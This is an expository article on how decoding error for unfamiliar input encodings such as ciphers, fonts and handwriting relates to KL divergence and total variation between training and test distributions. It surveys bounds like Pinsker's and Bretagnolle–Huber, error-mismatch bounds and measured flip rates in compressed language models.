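# Unfamiliar input encodings: how decoding error relates to the divergence between training and test distributions

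## Input encodings, decoding error and KL divergence

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. The same text can reach the model in many forms, called input encodings. For example, "The ship leaves at noon." becomes "Gur fuvc yrnirf ng abba." in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The model can also receive the sentence as a picture, printed in a blackletter font or handwritten in a logbook. The input is a string of letters in the first case and a grid of pixels in the second, but the ordinary sentence behind both, called the plaintext, is the same. Decoding means recovering the plaintext from the input.

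Models decode some encodings almost perfectly and fail on others. A common explanation is that models make more errors the further the test input lies from the training data. Testing this requires a measure of error and a measure of distance, usually KL divergence, and there is more than one reasonable choice of each.

Gerber, Clausner and colleagues describe millions of digitised historical pages, of which people can only ever transcribe a tiny share by hand. If distance from the training data predicted decoding error, a library could estimate how accurately software had read the rest without transcribing them. The question also matters for accessibility and security. A blind person whose software reads a letter aloud can't easily notice a wrong word, and safety training may cover fewer encodings than the model can read, as Gross, Kaya and colleagues discuss in *Demystifying Cipher-Following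 in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*.

### The encoding as a channel

In information theory, an encoding can be modeled as a channel that takes in a plaintext t and outputs an observation x with probability W(x | t). For rot-13, that probability is 1 for a single string and 0 for every other, and no two plaintexts share an output, so the channel loses no information. Handwriting is noisier because a person never writes "noon" the same way twice. W therefore spreads over a huge number of images, some of which could just as well have come from "moon". Even plain typed text passes through a channel with more than one possible output, because a language model reads tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed list, and the word "leaves" could arrive whole or as "lea" and "ves".

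The training distribution P gives the probability of each pair of plaintext and observation in training, and the test distribution Q gives its probability in the test data. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. The model learns a distribution M, which approximates P but in practice never equals it. A handwriting recognition model trains on actual pairs, each an image with its transcription. A language model trains mostly on text alone, and its training data includes a ciphertext next to its solution only where somebody posted both.

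The probability of a pair is the probability of the text times W(x | t), so a shift can enter through the texts, through the channel, or through both. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, sort the simple cases, and their scheme carries over if each possible plaintext counts as a class:

- In prior shift the texts change and the channel stays the same. The clerk stops writing logbooks and starts writing love letters.
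- In covariate shift some inputs become more or less common, but the right reading of each input stays what it was.
- In concept shift the inputs look the same as before and their right readings change.

Concept shift is the hardest kind of shift to handle. Suppose a model learns to decipher random letter codes, with every letter equally likely, in which each letter is moved three places along the alphabet. If the sender starts moving letters four places instead, the statistics of the ciphertext stay the same, but the model gets every letter wrong. Kouw and Loog point out that adapting to this kind of shift is impossible without labelled examples from the new setting. In practice, a new encoding usually combines different kinds of shift. Rot-13 English has different letter frequencies from plain English, and some strings also change their meaning. For example, "abba" is the name of a pop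 group in plain English but decodes to "noon" in rot-13.

### Counting errors

The strictest measure is exact match, which gives credit only when the output equals the correct text character for character. It is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it ignores how close a wrong answer is. Gross and colleagues used it to score models on writing words in ten ciphers, and they note that many of the zero scores came from answers only one or two characters off.

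Character error rate (CER) gives partial credit. It counts the fewest insertions, substitutions and deletions that turn the output into the correct text, and divides by the length of the correct text:

CER = (i + s + d) / n

OCR-D, a project on optical character recognition for historical prints, gives the example of German "ſind", spelled with the old long s, which a program read as "fmd". Correcting this takes three edits and the word has four letters, so the CER is 75%. The CER can exceed 100%, as when a program reads "noon" as "afternoon" and inserts five letters into a four-letter word, for a CER of 125%. OCR-D therefore also defines a normalised CER, which divides the number of edits by the edits plus the correct characters and here gives 5/9, or 56%. HIPE-eval, a shared evaluation of text recognition, uses the same ratio under the name character-level match error rate. One of its setups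 lowercases the text and strips the punctuation before scoring.

Those choices matter more than they seem to. Heigl (2020) explains in *CER?* that a missing comma counts as much as a wrong letter. "The ship leaves at moon." and "The ship leaves at noon" with no full stop both have one error in 24 characters, a CER of about 4%, though only the first error changes the meaning. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can store "ä" either as one character or as an "a" followed by an accent, so a tool that treats the two forms as different can report errors in a perfect transcription. Gerber and colleagues warn that even commonly used error rates from different tools are often not directly comparable.

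Accuracy on a task posed in the encoding is a more indirect measure. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced a share of the tokens in product reviews and other texts with unrelated tokens, and asked models the original question, such as whether the review was positive. If the replacements follow a fixed one-to-one table c, the task is still well defined, because a model can undo c and then answer as usual. But a model may also answer correctly from the words left untouched, without decoding anything. To control for this, *ICL CIPHERS* compares a reversible cipher, in which "school" becomes "apple" every time, with an irreversible one, in which each occurrence of "school" gets a fresh random replacement, so there is no table to learn. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, still judged 64.7% of Amazon reviews correctly under the irreversible cipher, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of decoding,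 and the gap in accuracy between the two ciphers is better evidence.

### Errors nobody could avoid

Some of the error belongs to the input and would trouble any reader. The best possible decision rule looks at each observation x and picks the plaintext that is most probable given x under Q. The Bayes error is how often even this rule is wrong:

Bayes error = 1 − Σₓ maxₜ Q(t, x)

Kouw and Loog illustrate the idea with the diagnosis of heart disease from cholesterol levels. The levels of healthy and ill patients overlap, so any threshold misclassifies some of them. In decoding, the overlap comes from the channel. The Bayes error is zero for text that the reader knows is in rot-13. If a single letter is encrypted by a shift cipher with a random, unknown key, the ciphertext carries no information about the original letter, and the best guess is E, which is right about one time in eight. The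 irreversible cipher of Fang and colleagues also limits what a reader can decode, because no amount of skill can recover a particular word that the random draw has erased.

The error mismatch, Δ, is the model's error minus the Bayes error, so it measures the part of the error that is due to the model. If the best possible reader would get 10% of the words in a smudged logbook wrong and the model gets 12% wrong, then Δ is two percentage points. Raw error rates include both parts, so comparing them across encodings can make a good model look bad when the handwriting is hard to read.

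### Measuring the distance between distributions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from Q to P is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) ln( Q(z) / P(z) )

where z runs over everything that can occur: symbols, images, or pairs of text and image. It is the average, over test data, of the log of how much likelier Q makes the data than P does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

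Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of |Q(z) − P(z)| and runs from 0 to 1. Cross-entropy is the model's average log loss on the test data, −Σ Q(z) ln M(z). It is the sum of the entropy of Q, which measures how unpredictable the test data are, and D(Q‖M). Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. It equals the number of options for which a uniform guess would have the same average log loss.

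A language with two symbols, A and B, is enough to see how these behave. Let training use them equally, P = (0.5, 0.5), and let the test text use A nine times in ten, Q = (0.9, 0.1). Then

D(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

D(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

The total variation is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4 in both directions. The table lists the other quantities for a model that has learned its training distribution exactly.

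| | Trained on P, tested on Q | Trained on Q, tested on P |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, test from training | 0.37 nats | 0.51 nats |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Entropy of the test data | 0.33 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 nats | 1.20 nats |
| Perplexity | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The two directions differ because they average over different data. D(Q‖P) weights each symbol by its frequency in the test data, so it grows when symbols that were rare in training are common in the test. Symbols that were common in training but are missing from the test have little effect on it. D(Q‖P) is the direction to use when a trained model is given new input.

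The asymmetry can be extreme. Suppose a model is trained equally on a hundred fonts, no two of which ever produce the same image, and tested on one of them. Then D(Q‖P) is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. If the model is instead trained on that one font and tested equally on all hundred, the divergence is infinite. The total variation is 0.99 in both cases, even though the training data in the first case includes the test font.

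The infinity comes from the fraction inside the logarithm. If a symbol makes up 1% of the test text but only one in a million training symbols, its term adds 0.09 nats. If it makes up one in a trillion training symbols, its term adds 0.23. The term grows slowly but without limit as the symbol gets rarer in training, and when P(z) is zero the whole sum is infinite, however small the symbol's share of the test text. By contrast, a symbol with a 1% share can change total variation by at most 0.01.

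A reported divergence is close to useless without the length of text it covers, such as a symbol or a page. Divergence adds up over independent symbols, so 0.37 nats per symbol is 37 nats over a hundred symbols. Its meaning also depends on whether z covers the inputs alone or pairs of input and plaintext. For the random codes, where the shift moved from three places to four, the divergence is zero between the inputs and infinite between the pairs. Most measurements in practice cover only the inputs, because the plaintext is not yet known.

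### What "out of distribution" means for a language model

Papers often call input from a new encoding out-of-distribution (OOD). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to measuring model confidence, describes OOD detection as rejecting any input dissimilar to the training set. A cat is clearly OOD for a classifier trained only on dog breeds, but it is much harder to decide which inputs are OOD for a language model.

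We can't tell whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) by looking for unfamiliar symbols. Every letter in "Gur fuvc yrnirf ng abba." is common in the training text, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, can only produce tokens from its own list. Looking for unfamiliar strings doesn't work much better. *LMD3* (2024), a study relating models' behaviour to the density of their training data, counts a query as in-distribution if it comes straight from the training corpus and OOD otherwise. This rule is explicit, but it classes nearly every sentence a person types as OOD, including the many that models handle without trouble.

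Low probability is not a reliable sign that text comes from a different distribution than the training data. A model trained on text with nine As to every B has an average log loss of 0.33 nats per symbol on ordinary training text, but only 0.11 on a page of nothing but As. The model therefore assigns the page a higher probability per symbol than ordinary training text, even though the page comes from a different distribution.

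Most models are pretrained on a vast general corpus before any narrower training, which complicates the question of what counts as training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that a drop in test performance may then reflect the distance from both bodies of data combined, and calls the design of a fair evaluation an open problem. One solution is to train a model from scratch on data one controls. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this with a small model of 25 million parameters, which read simple, typo-free children's stories one character at a time. They then put typos into the test stories, one per affected word. This shift is about as clean as one can get, though every character was still familiar and only the order was new. Large commercial models, by contrast, have surely seen plenty of typos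 on the web, yet the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano on a broad exam still fell from 91% to 86% when Suresh and colleagues misspelled one word in twenty.

Part of the confusion comes from the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD). The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that what counts as "the distribution" depends on the application, and notes that most work looks for new meanings or classes rather than changes in appearance. By that usage, rot-13 English isn't OOD, because its meaning is unchanged. Farquhar and Gal's *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* criticises defining OOD as simply a difference in distribution and separates four types. Ciphers and fonts seem to fit best under one of these, "transformed distributions".

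The definition of OOD that fits the mathematics of divergence is that Q differs from P. But under this definition, nearly every real test is OOD to some degree, and we can't call a single sentence "in" or "out" without knowing which source it came from.

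## How KL divergence bounds decoding error

Several theorems bound the extra decoding error that can result when the test distribution Q differs from the training distribution P. Some compare a decoder's error on Q with its error on P. Others compare a model's error on Q with the Bayes error, the lowest that any decoder could achieve. These are all upper bounds only, so a large divergence can occur with no extra errors. Only log loss has an exact relation to divergence.

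### Log loss

A model's average log loss on the test data, the cross-entropy, is the entropy of Q plus D(Q‖M):

−Σ Q(z) ln M(z) = −Σ Q(z) ln Q(z) + Σ Q(z) ln( Q(z) / M(z) )

The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so if one model's log loss is 0.2 nats higher than another's on the same test data, its divergence from Q is also exactly 0.2 nats higher. This comparison doesn't work across test sets, because their entropies can differ. A perfect model has a log loss of 0.69 nats per symbol on text that uses A and B equally, but 0.33 on text with nine As to every B.

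The divergence in this identity is D(Q‖M), where M is the distribution the model learned, and M can be much closer to Q than the training data was. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, point out that softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, never outputs zero. D(Q‖M) therefore stays finite when Q includes a string that never occurred in training, while D(Q‖P) is infinite.

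But a higher log loss doesn't always mean more decoding errors. Suppose the correct reading of a word is "noon". One model gives "noon" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.51, with the rest on "moon". Their log losses are 0.01 and 0.67 nats, but both decode the word correctly.

Measuring the log loss of a decoder also requires the plaintext, which is usually what we're missing. A tempting substitute is the model's own uncertainty, the entropy of M, which should roughly match its log loss if the model is well calibrated. Ahmed and Singh use a result by Braverman and colleagues to show how weak the guarantee is. If the divergence is at most ε nats per token over T tokens, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the gap between the two is at most

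√(2ε(T + 1)) · (T ln V + ln(1/ε))

Even for a very accurate model, with ε = 1/T, this is more than T ln V, the maximum entropy of T tokens. So a model can be close to Q in divergence and still have a misleading level of confidence over a long text.

### One decoder on two distributions

Suppose training has produced a decoder f that outputs the plaintext f(x) for each observation x, and nobody changes it afterwards. Let A be the set of all pairs (t, x) that f gets wrong. The error rate is P(A) on the training distribution and Q(A) on the test distribution. Total variation is the largest gap in probability over all events, and A is one event, so

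error on Q ≤ error on P + TV(P, Q)

Pinsker's inequality converts this into a statement about KL divergence:

error on Q ≤ error on P + √( D(Q‖P) / 2 )

These inequalities limit how much the error can change, but they don't determine whether it rises or falls. In the two-symbol language from earlier, P uses A and B equally, Q uses A nine times in ten, and D(Q‖P) is 0.37 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in error to 0.43, close to the actual total variation of 0.4. A decoder that misreads every A and no B goes from 50% error on P to 90% on Q, while one that misreads every B and no A goes from 50% to 10%.

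Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a proof of Pinsker's inequality that also shows where it wastes information. Applied to decoding, the proof first replaces each pair with a single fact, whether the decoder got it wrong. Discarding detail never increases a KL divergence. Writing e for the error rate on P and e′ for the error rate on Q, we get

e′ ln(e′/e) + (1 − e′) ln( (1 − e′)/(1 − e) ) ≤ D(Q‖P)

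The left side equals the integral of (e′ − x)/(x(1 − x)) from e to e′. Since x(1 − x) is never more than ¼, the integral is at least 2(e′ − e)², which gives Pinsker's inequality. Replacing x(1 − x) with ¼ makes the bound much looser when errors are rare. For a decoder with 1% error on P and a divergence of 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows an error of 23% on Q, but the inequality above allows only about 8%, so it is the better choice when the training error is known.

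The argument also works for measures that give partial credit. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, prove that if the loss on any one example lies between 0 and L, then

test loss ≤ training loss + (L/√2) · √D

Setting L to 1 gives the bound for error rates, including the normalised character error rate but not the ordinary one, which can exceed 1. Log loss also has no upper limit, so Nguyen and colleagues cap it at L by making the classifier give every class a probability of at least e^−L.

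They also split D into two parts. One is the divergence between the inputs (in their method, between the network's internal representations of the inputs), and the other is the average divergence between the correct answers given the input. The bound depends on both. For the random letter codes whose shift changed from three places to four, the first part is zero and the second is infinite. A library that measures only how unusual its scanned pages look therefore cannot calculate D unless it can assume that the correct reading of each image stayed the same.

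Pinsker's inequality stops being useful at 2 nats, where √(D/2) reaches 1. For larger divergences there is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( 1 − e^−D )

Canonne adapts a short proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality from Tsybakov. The sum of min(P, Q) over all outcomes is 1 − TV, and the sum of max(P, Q) is 1 + TV, so their product is 1 − TV². This product is at least the square of Σ√(PQ) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and that square is at least e^−D by Jensen's inequality. Total variation is therefore at most √(1 − e^−D), which is below 1 for every finite D. This bound is never more than a factor of √2 looser than Pinsker's, and according to *On f-Divergences* (2018), it is tighter when D exceeds 1.594 nats. An inequality by Vajda is always tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber, but Canonne finds it much more cumbersome to use.

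A bound below 1 can still be too loose to be useful. For the model trained equally on a hundred distinct fonts and tested on one of them, D is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Bretagnolle–Huber limits the total variation to 0.995, and the true value is 0.99. If the model's training error is 0.1%, the resulting bound on its test error is more than 99%. But the test font makes up a hundredth of the training data, so the test error would be only 10% even if every training error fell on that font. The ratio between Q and P is never more than 100 here, and using it directly gives a much tighter bound than using KL divergence, which averages the log of that ratio.

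### Picking the likeliest answer under a wrong model

The bounds so far compare one decoder's error under P with its error under Q. We can also measure how much worse a model does under Q than the best possible decoder. For each observation x, the best decoder picks the plaintext t* that is most likely under Q, while the model picks the plaintext t′ that is most likely under M. The error mismatch Δ for x is Q(t* | x) − Q(t′ | x).

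Speech recognition researchers at RWTH Aachen University have worked on this question since 2003. They write pr for the true distribution and q for the model's distribution, which correspond to Q and M here. (Their small q is therefore not Q.) The early bounds went through total variation. Since M rates t′ at least as highly as t*, we have

Q(t*) − Q(t′) ≤ [Q(t*) − M(t*)] + [M(t′) − Q(t′)]

and neither bracket can exceed the total variation. So Δ is at most twice the total variation, and by Pinsker's inequality at most √(2D). The factor of two appears because the model can underrate the right answer and overrate a wrong one at the same time.

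Two papers from 2013 skip total variation and find the exact limit: Nußbaum-Thom, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Error Bounds for Statistical Classifiers Based on the f-Divergence*, and Schlüter, Nußbaum-Thom and colleagues (2013), in *Novel Tight Classification Error Bounds under Mismatch Conditions based on f-Divergence*. For KL divergence it is

D(Q‖M) ≥ B(Δ), where B(Δ) = ½ [ (1 + Δ) ln(1 + Δ) + (1 − Δ) ln(1 − Δ) ]

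The formula gives the smallest divergence D at which a mismatch of Δ is possible. Inverting it gives the largest mismatch possible at a given divergence, which is about 0.44 at D = 0.1.

*Refined Statistical Bounds for Classification Error Mismatches with Constrained Bayes Error* (Yang, Eminyan et al., 2024) gives a simpler proof, roughly as follows.

1. Fix an observation x on which t* and t′ differ. Merge all other plaintexts into one group, which can't increase the divergence.
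2. Divide that group equally between t* and t′ and merge again. Two options remain. Q gives them probabilities (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2, where Δ is the mismatch at x, while M gives the second option at least half.
3. The divergence is smallest when M is as close to an even split as it can be while still preferring t′. In the limit it equals B(Δ).
4. Average over all observations. B is convex, so the average of B(Δ) over the observations is at least B of the average Δ.
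5. Add back the divergence between the inputs, which is never negative.

The last step means that the bound also holds for the conditional divergence alone, which is the average divergence between the probabilities that Q and M assign to the readings of the same input. If M gives every image the right probabilities for its readings, then Δ is zero, however rare such images were in training.

Equality holds, for example, when a smudged word in a logbook is "noon" 72% of the time and "moon" 28% of the time, and the model gives "moon" a probability just above 0.5. The divergence is 0.1 nats. The best reader picks "noon" and is wrong 28% of the time, while the model picks "moon" and is wrong 72% of the time, so Δ is 0.44. If the model instead gave "noon" a probability just above 0.5, the divergence would be practically the same, but Δ would be zero. Δ is also zero for a third model that is much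 too confident and gives "noon" a probability of 0.99, although its divergence is 0.70 nats, seven times as much.

The bound no longer limits the error once D reaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats, because B(1) = ln 2. A better proof could not change this without further assumptions. If the word is certainly "noon", and the model gives "moon" slightly more than half the probability and "noon" the rest, the divergence is just above ln 2 and the model is always wrong.

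### When the input is mostly unambiguous

The worst case with the smudged word depends on a Bayes error of 28%. Many tasks are far less ambiguous than that. Yang and colleagues note that people often get fewer than 1% of words wrong when transcribing speech, so the Bayes error there must be lower still. If the Bayes error is at most t, with t below one half, their refined bound is

D(Q‖M) ≥ (Δ + 2t) · B( Δ / (Δ + 2t) ) for Δ < 1 − 2t

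and for larger Δ the general bound still applies.

When t = 0, each input has exactly one correct reading, as with a cipher whose rule is known. Whenever the model picks a wrong reading, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that input is at least ln 2. An error rate of Δ therefore implies an average log loss of at least Δ ln 2, which means the error rate can't exceed the average log loss in bits. At D = 0.1 nats, the error rate is at most 14%.

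When some of the input is ambiguous, a smaller divergence can produce the same decoding error. Suppose that four fifths of the words in a logbook are unambiguous and the model decodes them perfectly. Each remaining word has two possible readings, one right 95% of the time and the other 5%, and the model gives them nearly equal probability, slightly favoring the less likely one. The Bayes error is 1%, the model's error is 19%, and the divergence is just under 0.1 nats. This is the highest error possible at that Bayes error and divergence.

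Yang, Eminyan and colleagues (2025), in *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning*, replace the refined bound with a straight line that is easier to use:

D(Q‖M) ≥ ln(2 − 2t) · Δ + β, where β = t · ( ln(1 − t) + ln t + 2 ln 2 )

With t = 0.01, the slope is 0.683 and β is −0.032, so at D = 0.1 the mismatch is at most 0.19, compared with 0.18 from the exact refined bound. The line is a good approximation only if Δ is much larger than t. At D = 0.01, the line gives 0.06, while the exact bound is 0.03.

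The table lists the ceilings for a range of divergences. For the first two, D is D(Q‖P) and the number is the most a fixed decoder's error can rise. For the last two, D is D(Q‖M) and the number is the largest possible Δ. "None" means the inequality sets no limit.

| D, in nats | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Mismatch, any Bayes error | Mismatch, Bayes error at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
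| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.71 | none | none |
| 2 | none | 0.93 | none | none |
| 5 | none | 0.997 | none | none |

Yang and colleagues checked their bounds by generating artificial pairs of distributions. The 2025 paper used 7 classes and 15 possible observations. The pairs fill the whole region that the bounds permit. The simulations confirm that the bounds are correct upper limits on the mismatch, and also show that a high divergence can occur with no mismatch.

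### A wrong prior over texts

A model can represent the encoding correctly but assign the wrong probabilities to plaintexts. For example, when the clerk switches from logbooks to love letters, the handwriting stays the same, but the recognition model still assigns "starboard" a higher probability than "sweetheart". Yang and colleagues (2025) represent this case by combining the true channel W(x | t) with a wrong prior M(t) over plaintexts. The channel cancels in the ratio between Q and M, so the divergence over pairs reduces to the divergence between the priors, D(Q(t)‖M(t)). The bounds on Δ above therefore apply directly to this divergence. They are also still tight, because a wrong prior alone is enough to produce the worst case.

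How much decoding error a wrong prior causes depends on the channel. In the worst case that Yang and colleagues construct, two texts produce the same observation, so a decoder can only choose between them using the prior. At the other extreme, if a model correctly treats its input as rot-13, only one plaintext fits each ciphertext, and the model recovers it as long as its prior gives that text a nonzero probability. The error is then zero even if the divergence between the priors is 50 nats.

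### Sentences, perplexity and word error rate

The analysis so far treats the plaintext as a single choice. If that choice is a whole sentence, Δ refers to the share of sentences with any mistake. Yang and colleagues also derive a version for individual words, which assumes that the output has the same length N as the correct text and counts the share of positions that are wrong. The divergence between two distributions over sentences is at least as large as the divergence at any one position, and therefore at least as large as the average over positions. The refined bound therefore holds with Δ averaged over positions, but D(Q‖M) is still the divergence of the whole sentence.

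That is a serious limitation, since divergence adds up along a text. For a passage of a hundred letters, the bound no longer limits the error once the average divergence per letter reaches 0.007 nats. A tighter proof would not fix this, because a model can get every letter wrong at about that divergence. Suppose that a model sees a long text in a shift cipher with a shift of three, and splits its probability almost evenly between shifts of three and four, with a slight preference for four. It then decodes every letter incorrectly, although the divergence over the whole text is only about ln 2, however long the text is.

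An upper bound based on the average divergence per token does hold if the model sees the correct preceding plaintext at each step. Steps 1 to 4 of the proof then apply to each token, with x standing for both the input and the preceding plaintext. The bound is not guaranteed if the model conditions on its own earlier output.

The word-level bound leads to a link between perplexity and word error rate, two quantities that speech researchers have long seen move together. Suppose that the acoustic part of a speech recognition system, which plays the role of the channel, is perfect. The only remaining flaw is the language model, whose cross-entropy on the text is the logarithm of its perplexity. Yang and colleagues obtain

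ln(perplexity) ≥ ln(2 − 2t) · WER + constant

where WER is the word error rate and the constant depends on the test data, including their entropy. Strictly, the bound is about the share of wrong positions. This is at least as large as the word error rate if the output is no longer than the correct text.

The inequality gives an upper bound on word error rate that rises with the log of perplexity, but it doesn't imply that a model with higher perplexity makes more mistakes. Earlier experiments found a log-linear relation between the two. Yang and colleagues say that confirming this relation in theory would require refined lower and upper bounds, with further constraints on the distributions.

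The perplexity here is also for a whole sentence, while papers usually report it per word. Cutting the perplexity per word from 100 to 90 lowers the log loss on a ten-word sentence by about 1.05 nats. The bound is informative only within a range 0.69 nats wide, so the worse of the two models lies outside it. The theory therefore can't explain why such an improvement often reduces errors in practice.

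### When only the inputs match

The divergence in these theorems is between distributions over pairs of text and observation, or over readings of the same observation. In *Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition*, Yang, Barkoczi and colleagues (2026) study what can be inferred from the inputs alone. Their system trains on recordings and unrelated text, without any transcriptions. Someone who has ciphertexts and ordinary books, but no decryptions, is in much the same position.

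In general, nothing can be said. A model can reproduce the distribution of the inputs exactly and still decode them wrongly, as with the random letter codes. Yang and colleagues get a bound only by adding two conditions:

- Each symbol of the plaintext produces its part of the observation independently, and in the same way at every position.
- The symbols differ in where they tend to occur, and no symbol's pattern of positions is a weighted sum of the others' patterns.

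The random letter codes fail the second condition, because every letter is equally likely everywhere. If both conditions hold and the model knows the true distribution of texts, then

Δ² ≤ 2N⁴ · C² · D( Q(x)‖M(x) )

where N is the length of the sequence and C measures how hard it is to tell the symbols apart by position. C is large when they are nearly indistinguishable.

The factor in front of D is very large. Yang and colleagues simulated sequences of three symbols with C at most 2, for which the factor can be as high as 648. At that value, the bound no longer limits the error once the divergence reaches 0.0015 nats. They also tested the second condition, which requires a certain number to differ from zero, on the transcripts of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. The condition held, but the number was only about 0.0003, which makes C very large. The result is useful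 for showing that learning from unpaired data is possible in principle and for justifying a training objective, but not for predicting the error rate of an actual system.

### Measured conversions in compressed models

The theorems only give upper bounds, so the typical effect of a given divergence has to be measured. The most thorough measurement so far is in Felicio (2026), *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. Felicio used nine kinds of alteration to make 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Some were compressed to save memory, for example by storing the weights with fewer bits or deleting some of them. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and recorded the flip rate, which is the share of positions where their top choices for the next token differed. The original model corresponds to Q and the copy to M. The study is evidence about how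 divergence turns into changed decisions, but it doesn't test ciphers or unfamiliar fonts, because the input encoding never changes.

Total variation predicted the flip rate closely. The ratio of flip rate to average total variation had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. At an average total variation of 0.05, roughly 5% of the top choices change, regardless of the compression method.

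No theorem requires the ratio to be near 1. The argument with the two brackets shows that a top choice can change only if the total variation at that token is at least half the gap in probability between the original model's two leading tokens. Felicio uses this to derive an upper bound on the flip rate, and the compressed copies' flip rates were a median of only 16% of that bound. The ratio is near 1 because of how compression's changes are spread over the tokens. Felicio reproduced it to within about 4% by adding random noise to the original models' scores, but warns that other changes, such as fine-tuning, may not behave like random noise.

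KL divergence was a worse predictor of changed token choices. For a given model and set of texts, the share of choices that changed rose roughly with the square root of KL. This is because a small disturbance moves the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of the disturbance. But the coefficient ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across combinations of model and text, so at a divergence of 0.01 nats the formula gives between 1.3% and 5.7% of choices changed.

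Most of this variation comes from averaging. Two texts of 100 tokens can both have an average KL of 0.01 nats, even if every token in the first has 0.01 nats while a single token in the second has 1 nat and the rest have none. The average of the square roots is 0.1 in the first text and 0.01 in the second, so the first should have far more flips. Felicio found that divergence was concentrated in this way in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for the divergence. It was spread much more evenly in ordinary encyclopedia text.

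This matters when people compare figures from different reports. Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with the higher flip rate had the lower divergence. With the same model and texts, this happened with KL in 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, it happened in 10.8% of pairs with KL and 1.3% with total variation.

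Felicio then registered five predictions before testing eight of the models on Python code, which the study hadn't used. The square-root relation held for all eight, and the ratio between flips and total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05. The other three predictions concerned the conversion from KL to flips, and each failed for at least half of the models. The prediction that all compression methods would stay within 5.5% of a common curve failed for all eight, though this was a strict test that most of the original data would also have failed. The typical deviation from the curve was 7.5%, up from 2.4% on the earlier texts, and the largest was 43%. With total variation in place of KL, the typical deviation on code was 2.7%. The conversion from KL to flips had been calibrated on five sets of texts, and it became unreliable on a sixth even though the models and compression methods were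 the same.

Total variation also failed in some cases. In a later test with three new models, the ratio fell to 0.91 on code for one of them, Mistral-Nemo.

A changed decision also isn't necessarily a mistake. Felicio compared two compressed copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. Both had a divergence of 0.10 nats on the mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. The copy compressed by deleting its smallest weights lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy, while the copy compressed with a method called Wanda gained 4.8.

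## Encodings absent from training, where the bounds stop working

If an encoding never occurs in training, D(Q‖P) is infinite and the total variation is 1. Every bound based on these two quantities then allows any error rate from 0% to 100%. A model can fail on every word of a new cipher or decode them all, depending on what it learned from the encodings it saw in training.

### Infinite divergence

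Suppose a sender invents an alphabet and writes every test document in it, and no training document contains any of its symbols. P gives every test document a probability of zero, so D(Q‖P) is infinite. The total variation is 1, because a document uses the invented alphabet with probability 1 under Q and 0 under P. The supports of P and Q (the sets of documents that can occur under each) are disjoint.

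New sequences of familiar symbols have the same effect. "Wkh vkls ohdyhv dw qrrq." is in rot-3 and contains only ordinary letters, but if the training source never produces such strings, the divergence is just as infinite. (P has to mean the source of the training documents, not the finite collection itself. Otherwise D would also be infinite for almost any newly written sentence in plain English.)

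Total variation also depends on the length of the text. If a new symbol makes up 1% of the test text, it may add only 0.01 to the total variation for a single character. For a page of 500 characters, the total variation is at least 0.993, because fewer than 1% of pages lack the symbol.

Whether a divergence is infinite or just very large makes little difference to the bounds. If one training document in a billion consisted of random letters, any ciphertext could occur by chance and the divergence would be finite. For a 100-letter English message in a new cipher, the divergence would still be more than 200 nats, far above the 2 nats at which Pinsker's inequality stops limiting the error. Replacing P with the model's own distribution M also keeps the divergence finite, but the error-mismatch bound requires a divergence below 0.69 nats for the whole text.

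### Inputs and readings

The bound by Nguyen and colleagues splits the divergence over pairs into a part for the inputs and a part for the readings. The same split, known as the chain rule, applies to the model's distribution M:

D( Q(t, x)‖M(t, x) ) = D( Q(x)‖M(x) ) + Σ Q(x) · D( Q(t | x)‖M(t | x) )

The first term is the input divergence, which measures how unusual the encoded texts are for the model. The second is the conditional divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for each reading with the correct probabilities.

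Only the conditional part affects decoding errors. A decoder picks the most likely plaintext for a given input, and M(x) cancels because it is the same for every candidate. A model could assign the rot-3 sentence above a probability of one in 10³⁰ and still decode it correctly.

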